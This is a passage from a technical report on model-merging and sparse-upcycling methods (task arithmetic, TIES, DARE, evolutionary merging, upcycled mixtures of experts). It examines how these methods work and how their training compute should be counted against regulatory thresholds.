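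Task vectors can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on encyclopedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The compute used for the toxic fine-tune is part of the new model's history, even though the task vector was subtracted rather than added.

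They also combined vectors by analogy. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, they took a vector from labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference between two vectors from unlabelled text, one from each site. The merged model therefore draws on three fine-tunes, two of which did not train directly on the task.

### TIES and DARE

Task vectors can interfere with each other. In the table, Solver's fine-tuning raised weight 2 by 0.30 and Coder's barely changed it, so the plain average keeps only about half of Solver's change. On weight 3, the two changes have opposite signs and partly cancel. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found that sign conflicts become more common as more models are merged. They also found that, across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest 20% of their changes did about as well as models that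 kept all of them.

TIES has three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest k% of the changes, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. Average only the non-zero changes that have the elected sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

For developers with no data on which to tune the settings, Yadav and colleagues recommend k = 20 and λ = 1. With only five weights that would leave one change per model, so this example keeps three:

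| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, trimmed | +0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Solver, trimmed | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | + | none |
| Average of agreeing changes | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Merged, λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Weights 2 and 4 now receive the full change from the one model that needed it. At weight 3, where the two models' changes conflict, TIES keeps all of Solver's change and none of Coder's, so the effect of Coder's training on that weight is lost.

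*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, which randomly drops changes from the task vectors. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the expected value of each change the same. At p = 0.9, about nine in ten changes become zero and the rest grow tenfold. Each unit in the network adds up thousands of these changes, each multiplied by an input, so the random errors tend to cancel. Dropping changes also makes two vectors less likely to change the same weight. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes with little loss, and higher values of p worked for larger models. They did all their merging on CPUs.

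The trick depends on the changes being small. The variance that DARE adds to a unit's output is

p/(1−p) × Σ (Δw_j × x_j)²,

where Δw_j is the change to the weight on input x_j. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning typically changes a weight by no more than 0.002, but that continued pretraining on a large amount of new text can quickly bring the changes to around 0.03. That is 15 times as much, so the variance is 225 times as large, and DARE stops working. DARE is therefore suited to parents that have done little training since they separated.

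### Why averaging needs a shared base

All these methods assume that a point between two good models is also a good model. One can check this by moving along the straight line between two sets of weights and measuring the error on the way. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints:

barrier = max over α of E(αθ_1 + (1−α)θ_2) − ½(E(θ_1) + E(θ_2)), with α from 0 to 1.

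If the barrier is about zero, the models are linearly mode connected.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when this happens. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, finished training each copy with the data in a different random order, and measured the barrier between them. With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights, and in all but the smallest network the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies also shared the first 3% of the training run for a small network called ResNet-20, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50. In the networks they checked, the results were the same when both copies trained for a full run after the split, so the shorter separate training did not explain why the barrier disappeared.

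Coder and Solver in the first invented tree shared more than 99.8% of their compute, so they easily meet this condition. In principle, parents could share far less. If the 20% figure held for a language model, a developer could split a run after a fifth of the training, finish both branches and average them, using 1.8 times the compute of a single run.

Distance matters as well as history. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give an upper bound on the damage from averaging two models:

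loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖².

K is the greatest curvature of the loss in the region, and ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling this distance can quadruple the increase in loss from merging. Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually stay close together, while models trained from different random initial weights end up far apart.

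Part of that distance has no effect on what the models do, because the hidden units in a layer can come in any order, provided their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. For example, a network might have one input, two hidden units and one output, with each hidden unit passing on positive values and turning negative ones into zero. In model A, unit 1 has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, while unit 2 has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives the same output as A for every input. But averaging the two models gives both units an incoming weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network always outputs zero.

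Because of this permutation symmetry, a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings, or about 10^3498 for three layers of 512 units. Two models trained separately will almost never end up with the same ordering. Fine-tuning leaves the order unchanged, so unit 500 in Coder still does roughly the same job as unit 500 in Solver.

### What alignment can repair

Reordering one model's units to match the other's would be enough if their order were the only problem. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) does this by pairing units with similar weights, one layer at a time, until the match stops improving. This takes seconds to a few minutes. For wide image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the barrier between independently trained models fell to zero. On the larger ImageNet set it fell by 67%, and for narrow networks a clear barrier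 remained. Song and Zheng add that averaging even well-matched networks can leave the signals between layers at the wrong strength, which rescaling can partly correct.

Aligning transformers takes more than reordering their units. One can also reorder their attention heads and rotate the whole space in which the layers exchange information without changing the outputs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used these wider symmetries to find the first paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026) extended this to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They first match the units by their weights, then use gradient descent to adjust the rotations and related transformations of both models so that randomly chosen blends have lower loss.

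For two separately trained versions of Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion parameters, the barrier in the loss was 4.60 with no alignment. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, the worst blend had about 100 times its parents' perplexity. Matching the weights alone didn't help, leaving a barrier of 4.75. The 2025 method reduced the barrier to 0.42, and Li and Shen's reduced it to 0.23. Even at 0.23, the worst blend's perplexity is 26% higher than its parents', although training both parents took twice the compute of training one. The barrier also stayed low for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, so scale alone does not explain when the method works.

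Every step of this kind of alignment runs a blended model forwards and backwards, so it uses at least about as much compute per token as ordinary training, though Li and Shen adjust only the transformations and leave what each model computes unchanged. The parent models must have the same architecture and dimensions, and compatible tokenizers. Reordering or rotating can't help much if the two models solve the task in different ways. Song and Zheng cite work showing that models which rely on different features of the data have no simple low-loss path between them.

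### Stacking layers

In stacking, which hobbyists call "frankenmerging", the developer takes some layers from one model and some from another and puts them in sequence. The parents may come from different base models as long as their layers fit together. Stacking copies the weights without doing any arithmetic on them, but the new model usually has more layers than either parent and so uses more compute per token.

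Stacking layers from different models often fails because each layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used a common recipe to stack layers from Japanese and mathematical models. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model, which unlike a grown model had no further training, solved none of 250 mathematics problems in Japanese.

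### Evolutionary merging

Every method described above leaves some choices open, such as which models to use, what share of changes to keep, and the value of λ. Trying the options one by one is laborious. Ilharco and colleagues, for example, tested task vectors from 427 public models to improve their own fine-tunes. Akiba and colleagues, at the company Sakana AI, used an evolutionary algorithm to make these choices. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper in January 2025, according to an update to the company's announcement of the method (Sakana AI, 2024).

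Their main experiment merged three 7-billion-parameter fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. One was a Japanese model and the other two specialised in mathematics. The aim was a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese.

In weight space, they used TIES with DARE and gave each parent two settings, one for how strongly its changes count and one for the share of changes to keep. The search therefore had six numbers to choose. (They also tried separate settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement.) The algorithm, CMA-ES, works without gradients, as *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) explains:

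1. Draw a batch of candidate settings from a multivariate normal distribution.
2. Build the merged model for each candidate and score it.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, and reshape its spread so that promising directions become more likely.
4. Repeat.

The score was accuracy on 1,069 school word problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The team ran 1,000 trials and tested the highest-scoring merge on 250 other problems. Its strengths were similar for all three parents and added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the changes instead of averaging them. It also kept a much larger share of the Japanese model's changes than of the other parents' changes. The Japanese model had gone through continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens. DARE tends to fail in such cases, but keeping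 more of the changes seems to have avoided the problem.

The second search varied the order of the layers and left their weights unchanged. Akiba and colleagues laid out the 64 layers of two models in sequence, repeated the sequence three times, and had the algorithm switch each of the 192 positions on or off. That makes 2^192 possible models, or about 6 × 10^57. The search also tuned factors that scale the signal between layers, to reduce the mismatch that ruins naive stacking. Removing these factors from a finished model lowered its performance by more than 20%. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, scored on batches of 200 questions. Leaving out a layer helped some models; for example, one 13-billion-parameter mathematics model improved on the Japanese problems when the team deleted its layer 30.

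Later work lets the search vary more. *Improving Model Merging with Natural Niches* also evolves the boundaries between merged blocks of weights, which earlier methods fixed in advance, and maintains a varied population of good models to merge from. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* likewise moves from finding one recipe towards evolving a population of specialised models. Searching this larger space well may take more tests.

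### What the searches cost

A trial consists of building a candidate and testing it. Building it takes perhaps 10^11 operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. Testing takes forward passes only, at 2N FLOP per token. For 1,000 candidates, each answering 1,000 questions of 500 tokens, that is

1,000 × 1,000 × 500 × 2 × (7 × 10^9) = 7 × 10^18 FLOP.

The table's figures for the two searches by Akiba and colleagues also assume 500 tokens per question. For the layer search, they assume 10 billion parameters per candidate, the size of its final model. The comparison for the 7-billion-parameter models assumes a parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter comparison is with Base.

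| Step | New compute, in FLOP | Share of one parent's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1 part in 45 trillion |
| 1,000 candidates, 1,000 questions each | 7 × 10^18 | 1 part in 12,000 |
| Akiba and colleagues, weight search | 7.5 × 10^18 | 1 part in 11,000 |
| Akiba and colleagues, layer search | 2.6 × 10^19 | 1 part in 3,300 |

If the candidates and the parent both have N parameters, a search that processes T tokens takes 2NT FLOP and pretraining on D tokens takes 6ND. The ratio is T/(3D), which doesn't depend on model size. The same search with 70-billion-parameter candidates would take ten times as much compute, but it would be an even smaller share of the compute for pretraining on Base's 15 trillion tokens, about 1 part in 90,000.

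Fine-tuning the parents can also take more compute than the search. Continued pretraining of the Japanese parent on 100 billion tokens took about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 560 times as much as the weight search. Akiba and colleagues put this training at more than 10,000 GPU-hours, which is consistent with that estimate, since 10,000 hours on A100s at half their peak speed come to 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

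The weight search used little compute compared with pretraining, but much more than ordinary fine-tuning. Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned the same parent models on the same 1,069 problems, going through them three times. At 500 tokens per problem, a full fine-tuning run takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute for the search. The search produced the better model, which solved 52% of the test problems, against 43% for the best fine-tuned model.

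The 500-token assumption suits models from 2023, but models that reason at length before answering can write many times more. At 20,000 tokens per question, the search over 1,000 candidates would take 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/300 of the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter parent. To reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP by testing alone, a developer would have to run 7-billion-parameter candidates on about 7 trillion tokens.

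## Does a merged model gain anything from having several parents?

The sum of every parent's full training compute is a sensible guide to a merged model's capability only if each parent contributes roughly in proportion to its training compute. How far that holds depends on whether the parents are copies of each other, fine-tunes of one base model, or independently trained models.

### Copies and near-copies

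Suppose a developer copies Base, the invented 70-billion-parameter model, and averages the two copies. Their weights are identical, so the result is Base again, and a single model needs exactly Base's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to match it. The plain sum of the parents' training compute, though, is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's upper threshold.

So the parents have to differ, and a short calculation shows how much that can help. Near a low point, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, and a model's excess loss (its height above the bottom) grows with the square of its distance from the bottom. Suppose k parents all have the same excess loss e, and the displacements of any two of them have correlation ρ, allowing for the curvature of the bowl. The excess loss of their average is then

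e × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

For copies, ρ is 1 and the average is no better than its parents. For parents with unrelated errors, ρ is 0 and averaging ten of them cuts the excess loss to a tenth. At ρ = 0.5, ten parents cut it by 45%, and no number of parents can cut it by more than half, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all the parents share. (This is a simplified version of a derivation in ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*.)

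Parents that differ only in their random seed are close to copies of each other. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its 111-billion-parameter model of that name, describes training several versions of a multilingual specialist with different seeds and averaging them. Averaging gave a slight boost after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, but none after preference tuning, which trains it on choices between answers.

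Checkpoints from one run are also closely related, but averaging them gives much the same benefit as lowering the learning rate at the end of an ordinary run. ByteDance averaged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The score of an MoE with 1.3 billion active parameters rose from 31.1 to 36.6, and that of one with 10 billion rose from 54.3 to 61.6. The averages finished about level with a run that lowered its learning rate over the same number of tokens, so a single model would have needed about the same compute as the run that produced the checkpoints. The advantage also tends to fade with further training. When ByteDance continued training from averaged weights, the loss converged with that of a run continued from the latest checkpoint. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, accordingly treats checkpoint averaging as an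 optimisation technique.

Once training was complete, averaging 15 checkpoints gave an overall score nearly one point higher than averaging three, although early in training extra checkpoints made the merged model worse. ByteDance settled on ten, spaced about 8 billion tokens apart for the smaller model. If the last of them comes at 1.4 trillion tokens, the run has used 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP by then. Adding up the compute used to reach each of the ten checkpoints counts their shared training repeatedly and gives 1.06 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold.

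### Fine-tunes of one base

In early work on "model soups", Wortsman and colleagues concluded that averaging several fine-tunes often gives a better model than picking the best one. They compared the soup with the fine-tunes it was made from, so their results don't show how much more training a single fine-tune would have needed to match it.

Merging helps more when the parents specialize in different tasks. The most striking example is the Japanese mathematics model that Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI built from three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. The parents solved 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% of the test problems, and the merged model solved 52.0%. Llama 2, a general model with ten times as many parameters, solved 18.0%. The test required both mathematics and Japanese, and each parent was weak in one of them, so the merged model could score far above its parents without surpassing them at either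 skill. It also averaged 70.5 on nine general Japanese tasks, against 66.1 for the Japanese parent, though it was worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The same experiments count against adding the parents' compute together. With standard settings instead of an evolutionary search, a TIES merge of these three parents solved 4.4% of the problems, fewer than any parent, and a merge with DARE and TIES solved 35.2%. These two merges and the evolved one inherited exactly the same compute. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the pool, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%, while the plain sum of compute would have nearly quadrupled if all eleven models descended from Mistral-7B. We don't know how much compute a single model would have needed to match the merge. The natural comparison is one model trained on all the parents' data, but much of that data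 isn't public.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, could make that comparison because they trained every model themselves. They fine-tuned four sizes of Google's PaLM-2 separately on each of eight kinds of task, such as summarisation and sentiment analysis, and merged two, four, six or eight of the resulting specialists. They also trained a multitask model on all eight kinds together. The table gives their results for eight specialists merged by task arithmetic, starting from versions of PaLM-2 already trained to follow instructions. A score of 1 equals the performance of the relevant specialist on trained tasks and of the base model on new tasks.

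| Parameters | Trained tasks, merged | Trained tasks, multitask | New tasks, merged | New tasks, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 8 billion | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 24 billion | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 64 billion | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

On the trained tasks, the merge did worse than both the specialists and the multitask model at every size. On new tasks, it beat the base model at every size but beat the multitask model only at 64 billion parameters. The quality of the base model mattered a great deal. When the specialists came from the plain pretrained 64-billion-parameter model, a merge of two kept 80% of their performance on the trained tasks, and a merge of eight kept 67%.

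Training one multitask model on both Coder's and Solver's data takes Base's compute once plus the compute for the two fine-tunes, which equals the merge's total with shared ancestors counted once. Where joint training wins, a single model can therefore do better than the merge without using more compute than that total. The merge did better on new tasks at 64 billion parameters, but Yadav and colleagues give no figures for multitask models trained with larger budgets, so how much extra compute a multitask model would need to match it is unknown.

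Joint training isn't better at everything, either. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) compared five specialists with the fine-tuned multitask version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The specialists matched or beat it on their own benchmarks, except in coding, where the multitask model was well ahead. A developer who struggles to balance a joint training run may reasonably prefer to merge specialists.

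### How the gain grows with more parents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on the number of parents. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and code. They then tested 10,866 merged models. The expected loss for a merge of k specialists with N parameters each closely followed

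L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b),

where b is a small constant. L∞ is a floor that gets lower as the base model gets larger, and adding parents doesn't change it. A depends on how much the specialists' weight changes vary around their mean, with more weight on directions in which the loss curves steeply. If the specialists are identical, A is zero and extra parents do nothing, as in the case of the copies. If they differ, averaging cancels more and more of what is peculiar to each one, and the merge approaches a model with the mean of all their changes. It can't get past that point however many parents it has.

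At 32 billion parameters, the loss averaged over subjects fell from 0.493 with one specialist to 0.430 with nine. Six specialists were typically enough for 90% of that improvement. Going from six parents to nine therefore increases the plain sum of the parents' training compute by half, but typically adds only the last tenth of the improvement.

According to the fitted curves, merging nine 7-billion-parameter specialists by plain averaging gives a loss of about 0.49, the same as the average single specialist at 32 billion parameters. If the 7-billion and 32-billion base models trained on the same number of tokens, the larger one took 4.6 times as much pretraining compute, which gives a rough measure of the gain from merging. This is about half the ninefold increase given by a plain sum over the parents, but far more than the increase when shared ancestors are counted only once.

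But this comparison favors merging, because the loss for "one specialist" is averaged over all nine specialists and so includes the biology model's loss on algebra. A fairer comparison is with one 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on all nine subjects, which needs only one pretraining run. Wang and colleagues describe merging as approaching that model's performance, not exceeding it. They do not report how much joint training it would take to match each merge.

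Adding specialists can keep improving a merge for longer when the pool is more varied. In merges of up to 16 fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, including Japanese, Korean and medical ones, the average loss fell from 0.777 with two specialists to 0.687 with eight and 0.644 with 16. The last eight accounted for about a third of the improvement. On code, though, the loss was lowest with 12 specialists and rose slightly after that.

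Wang and colleagues used the same fine-tuning recipe throughout, so their law does not show whether parents fine-tuned with more compute contribute more. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) tested this by varying the length of fine-tuning. Image classifiers trained for 2,048 steps were more accurate on their own tasks than those trained for 256 steps, an eighth of the fine-tuning compute (90.0% against 88.4%). But merges of the briefly trained classifiers were about 3% more accurate than merges of the others under task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For language models, longer training raised the parents' accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the accuracy of their merges by at least 2.4%. Merges of language models with up to 3 billion parameters also improved with moderate fine-tuning and got worse after that.

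### A better average and a lower peak

Whether a merge gains anything also depends on which parent one compares it with. Wang and colleagues merged five specialists based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using task arithmetic. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the score rose from 0.411 for one specialist to 0.469 for the merge of all five. The individual benchmarks look rather different:

| Benchmark | Average specialist | Best specialist | Merge of all five |
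|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.180 | 0.468 | 0.272 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.369 | 0.835 | 0.679 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.251 | 0.545 | 0.251 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 0.296 | 0.543 | 0.421 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 0.481 | 0.558 | 0.569 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.390 | 0.432 | 0.408 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.485 | 0.540 | 0.528 |
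| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.505 |

The merged model matched or beat the average specialist on all eight benchmarks, but it beat the best specialist on only two, by about a hundredth each time. On competition mathematics, the hardest of the mathematics tests, it scored little more than half as high as the best specialist. A user who wants one model for everything would probably choose the merged model. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill would have more reason to look at the specialist in that skill, even though the specialist used less total compute than the merged model under every counting method that includes the parents.

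*FusionEval* (2026) finds similar losses in merges of specialists based on Alibaba's Qwen3. It reports both their average performance and their performance on the benchmark where they retain the least of the specialist's skill. For the 4-billion-parameter models, a plain average of the weights scored 33.8 on using software tools. The tool specialist scored 66.0 and specialists in other subjects scored just under 30, so the merge lost most of what the tool training had added. With 8-billion-parameter models, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 46.0, but the worst-retained skill was still at about half the specialist's level.

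A merged model usually keeps more of its specialist parents' gains than simple dilution would suggest, though the share it keeps falls as parents are added. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) measured this by averaging specialists of a model that makes each decision in a single pass. Two specialists kept 75% of their gains on average, three kept 61% and four kept 52%. If the gains had shrunk in proportion to each specialist's weight in the average, these figures would have been 50%, 33% and 25%. General accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

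### Merging specialists in production

Cohere merges models largely for organisational reasons. *Command A* explains that separate teams can each build a specialist with their own methods and data, and that Cohere can rebalance the final model without retraining it. The first specialists all start from one model that already follows instructions. Cohere averages them, trains a second set from that average on preference data, and averages again. It then trains the result further to repair any damage and adjust its style. Plain weighted averages worked about as well as the more complicated methods Cohere tried. Testing was the most demanding part because the developers tracked 500 metrics.

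Cohere's merge for Command A scored 1.8% lower on average than the specialist models it combined, with the largest drop in coding. Some of the best reasoning models made the merge worse. Cohere found that consistency among the specialists mattered more than their individual strength, so it included a little data from other subjects in each one's training. The finished Command A beat Cohere's coding specialist at fixing bugs in real software projects (26.8 against 23.4 on SWE-bench Verified), but the further training after the merge may account for that. Cohere doesn't report a joint training run for comparison, so the compute that a single model would have needed is unknown here too.

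The plain sum overcounts even more when models are merged in rounds. If each of two rounds combines six specialists, the plain sum counts the original pretraining 36 times, so a base model that took 3 × 10^23 FLOP would push the total above 10^25 FLOP. Other large developers have explained less about their merging. ByteDance notes that the technical reports for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 mention merging during pretraining without giving details.

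### Independently trained models

In the formula for the bowl, the ideal parents have unrelated errors. Models trained from different random weights seem to come closest to this. They share no ancestor, so adding up their training compute counts no work twice. But they tend to be in different bowls, so averaging them usually ruins the merged model.

Aligning the networks first can prevent most of the damage, but it doesn't by itself produce a gain. Even after Li and Shen's alignment, the worst blend of two Pythia-1B models was worse than its parents. Judged by loss, that blend is equivalent to a model trained with less compute than either parent, though both the plain sum and the count of physical work give it twice the compute of one parent. The barrier alone isn't enough to work out how much from-scratch training would match the best blend.

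It is hard to justify adding up large amounts of pretraining compute for a merged model. Fine-tunes merge well largely because they share a base model, which accounts for most of their compute. Parents with separate pretraining runs have more distinct compute, but simple averaging can't make use of it.

### The case for the plain sum

A regulator might still prefer the plain sum because it is easy to audit, requiring only each parent's published total and no family tree or tests. The developer can't lower the figure by claiming an ancestor that nobody can verify, or by choosing a benchmark on which the merge does badly. The plain sum is also never lower than the compute physically used, so any error is an overcount, which favours oversight. Some overcounting is reasonable if the extra duties are light and missing a dangerous model would be very harmful.

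The overcount depends on the shape of the tree and has little to do with capability. It is about twofold for two fine-tunes, tenfold for ten checkpoints and 36-fold for the two-round merge. A developer who averages ten checkpoints would report ten times as much compute as one who instead lowers the learning rate at the end of the run, though their models would be about equally good. A developer could also avoid the doubled total for Coder and Solver by training one model on both sets of data, which would probably give a better model. A rule that overcounts this way would put many harmless merges under supervision and give developers a reason to change their methods without making anything safer.

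Auditing would be only somewhat harder if the regulator started from the plain sum and let developers subtract the repeated compute of shared ancestors they can document. For its mathematics model, Sakana AI would mainly need to document that all three parents descend from Mistral-7B, which takes a single line.

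## How does sparse upcycling work, and how much compute does it save?

Unlike a merged model, an upcycled model needs a lot of further training, which makes it easier to measure how much its inherited compute helps. Researchers can train the same mixture of experts from random weights, on as many tokens as the upcycled model received after its conversion, and compare the two. The upcycled model starts well ahead, but in most of the studies below, the model trained from scratch eventually catches up.

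### The conversion

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the method at Google. It has five steps:

1. Choose which layers of a trained dense transformer to convert. Komatsuzaki and colleagues usually chose half of them.
2. In each chosen layer, copy the feed-forward block once for every expert. Their models had 32 experts per layer.
3. Add a router with random weights in front of the copies.
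4. Copy all the other weights unchanged, including the attention blocks.
5. Continue training, with the learning rate picking up where the parent's schedule stopped.

The later studies mostly convert every layer and use eight experts, with the router choosing two for each token.

Immediately after the conversion, the new model can compute exactly what its parent computed. An MoE layer outputs a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, and at this point all the experts compute the same f(x). If the router gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.6f(x) + 0.4f(x) = f(x). This works only if the chosen experts' weights add up to 1. Some routers divide the weight among all the experts. With eight experts, an untrained router of this kind gives each about 1/8, so choosing two shrinks the layer's output to about a quarter of f(x). Komatsuzaki and colleagues saw quality drop right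 after the conversion, though further training made up for it. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 helped their vision models but slightly hurt their language models.

### Making the copies diverge

Eight identical experts are no better than one, so the extra parameters only help once the experts do different things. The experts diverge because the router sends them different tokens. The gradient for an expert's parameters comes from the tokens it processes, and each token counts in proportion to the weight the router gave that expert. Two copies that always received the same tokens with the same weights would get the same updates and stay identical.

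As long as all the experts give the same output and the chosen weights add up to 1, changing the router doesn't change the prediction, so the prediction error gives the router no gradient. At first, the router learns only from the load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that developers use to spread tokens evenly over the experts. Its choices start to affect the prediction only as the experts' outputs become different. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which describes a family of upcycled multilingual models, notes that plain copying makes experts less likely to diversify.

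Researchers have tried to fix this by adding random noise to each copy, with disappointing results. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise made almost no difference and a lot did harm. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) saw no improvement from noise in *OLMoE*. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) also saw none in preliminary tests, reported in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*.

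*Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) had more success by replacing part of each copy. For every expert, the method picks a random fraction r of the hidden units and leaves the rest intact. It redraws all the incoming and outgoing weights of the picked units from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the old values. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues also tested adding noise to half of the individual weights, which would disturb nearly every unit. Because Drop-Upcycling replaces a different set of units in each expert, k chosen experts share about (1 − r)^k of the parent's units, or a quarter for two experts with r = 0.5.

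Nakamura and colleagues trained the parent models on 1 trillion tokens and the MoEs on 500 billion. MoEs made from plain copies started well but then improved slowly. The Drop-Upcycling models improved about as fast as MoEs trained from scratch and stayed ahead of them throughout.

Random replacement throws away some of what the parent learned. *SPRI* (2026) points out that this matters most when a developer can do little further training, and it derives the differences between experts from the parent's weights instead.

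### Smaller experts

Many newer MoEs have a large number of small experts. Nvidia's upcycling method creates these by splitting the parent's feed-forward block before copying it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes a training library for large models, gives an example in which a block is split into halves A and B and each half is duplicated, making four experts. The method also duplicates the router's starting weights, so the A and B in each pair receive equal scores and the router always picks one A and one B, which together reproduce the parent's block.

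The outputs still need rescaling. The parent's block adds A's output to B's, whereas a router that divides its weight among four experts multiplies each expert's output by about a quarter. *DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives Nvidia's correction, which in this example multiplies each of the block's three weight matrices by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.

### Experts from separately trained parents

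Branch-Train-MiX makes the experts different before the conversion. Nakamura and colleagues tested it with a dense model trained on 1 trillion tokens. They trained three copies of it on another 100 billion tokens each, one on Japanese, one on English and one on code. The feed-forward blocks of the original and the three copies then became the experts, each used twice to make eight. They averaged all the other weights across the four models, so Branch-Train-MiX combines upcycling with merging. Training then continues on the whole model.

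How well this works is unclear. Nakamura and colleagues found that these models improved slowly, much like plain copies. They cite work by the developers of Mixtral, an MoE, suggesting that training on separate subjects doesn't produce the differences that experts need. In tests by Lou and colleagues, however, Branch-Train-MiX did better than plain copying and slightly better than Drop-Upcycling, although it had 540 billion tokens of training after the parent and the other two had 500 billion.

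### What the new training costs

New compute depends on the parameters that are active for each token. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, split these into the part that every token uses and the K experts chosen for it:

P_active = P_always + K × P_expert

New compute = 6 × P_active × D₂

Here D₂ is the number of training tokens after the conversion, and D₁ is the number used to train the parent. In the dense models that Liew and colleagues used, the attention and feed-forward blocks have parameters in the ratio 4 to 12. Using two full-size experts per token raises the active total from 4 + 12 = 16 to 4 + 2 × 12 = 28, so each token takes 1.75 times as much compute as in the parent. In Nvidia's example with two half-size experts, the active total stays at 16, so the compute per token doesn't rise.

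Training can take more chip time even when FLOP per token does not increase. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and an MoE with the same number of active parameters, and the MoE processed 23,600 tokens per second per GPU, compared with 37,500 for the dense model. An auditor who estimated the MoE's compute from chip-hours, assuming the dense model's efficiency, would overestimate it by about 60%.

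Published savings often leave out the compute used to train the parent model. Nakamura and colleagues report that their MoE with 5.9 billion active parameters performed about as well as a dense 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, for about a quarter of the training compute. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP for training the MoE on 500 billion tokens. If the dense model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the default for dense models in the study, it took 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The reported quarter therefore seems to count only the compute used after upcycling. Judging by the MoE's active parameters, the parent had roughly 3.5 billion parameters. Training it on 1 trillion tokens would add 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, bringing the total to about half of the dense model's compute.

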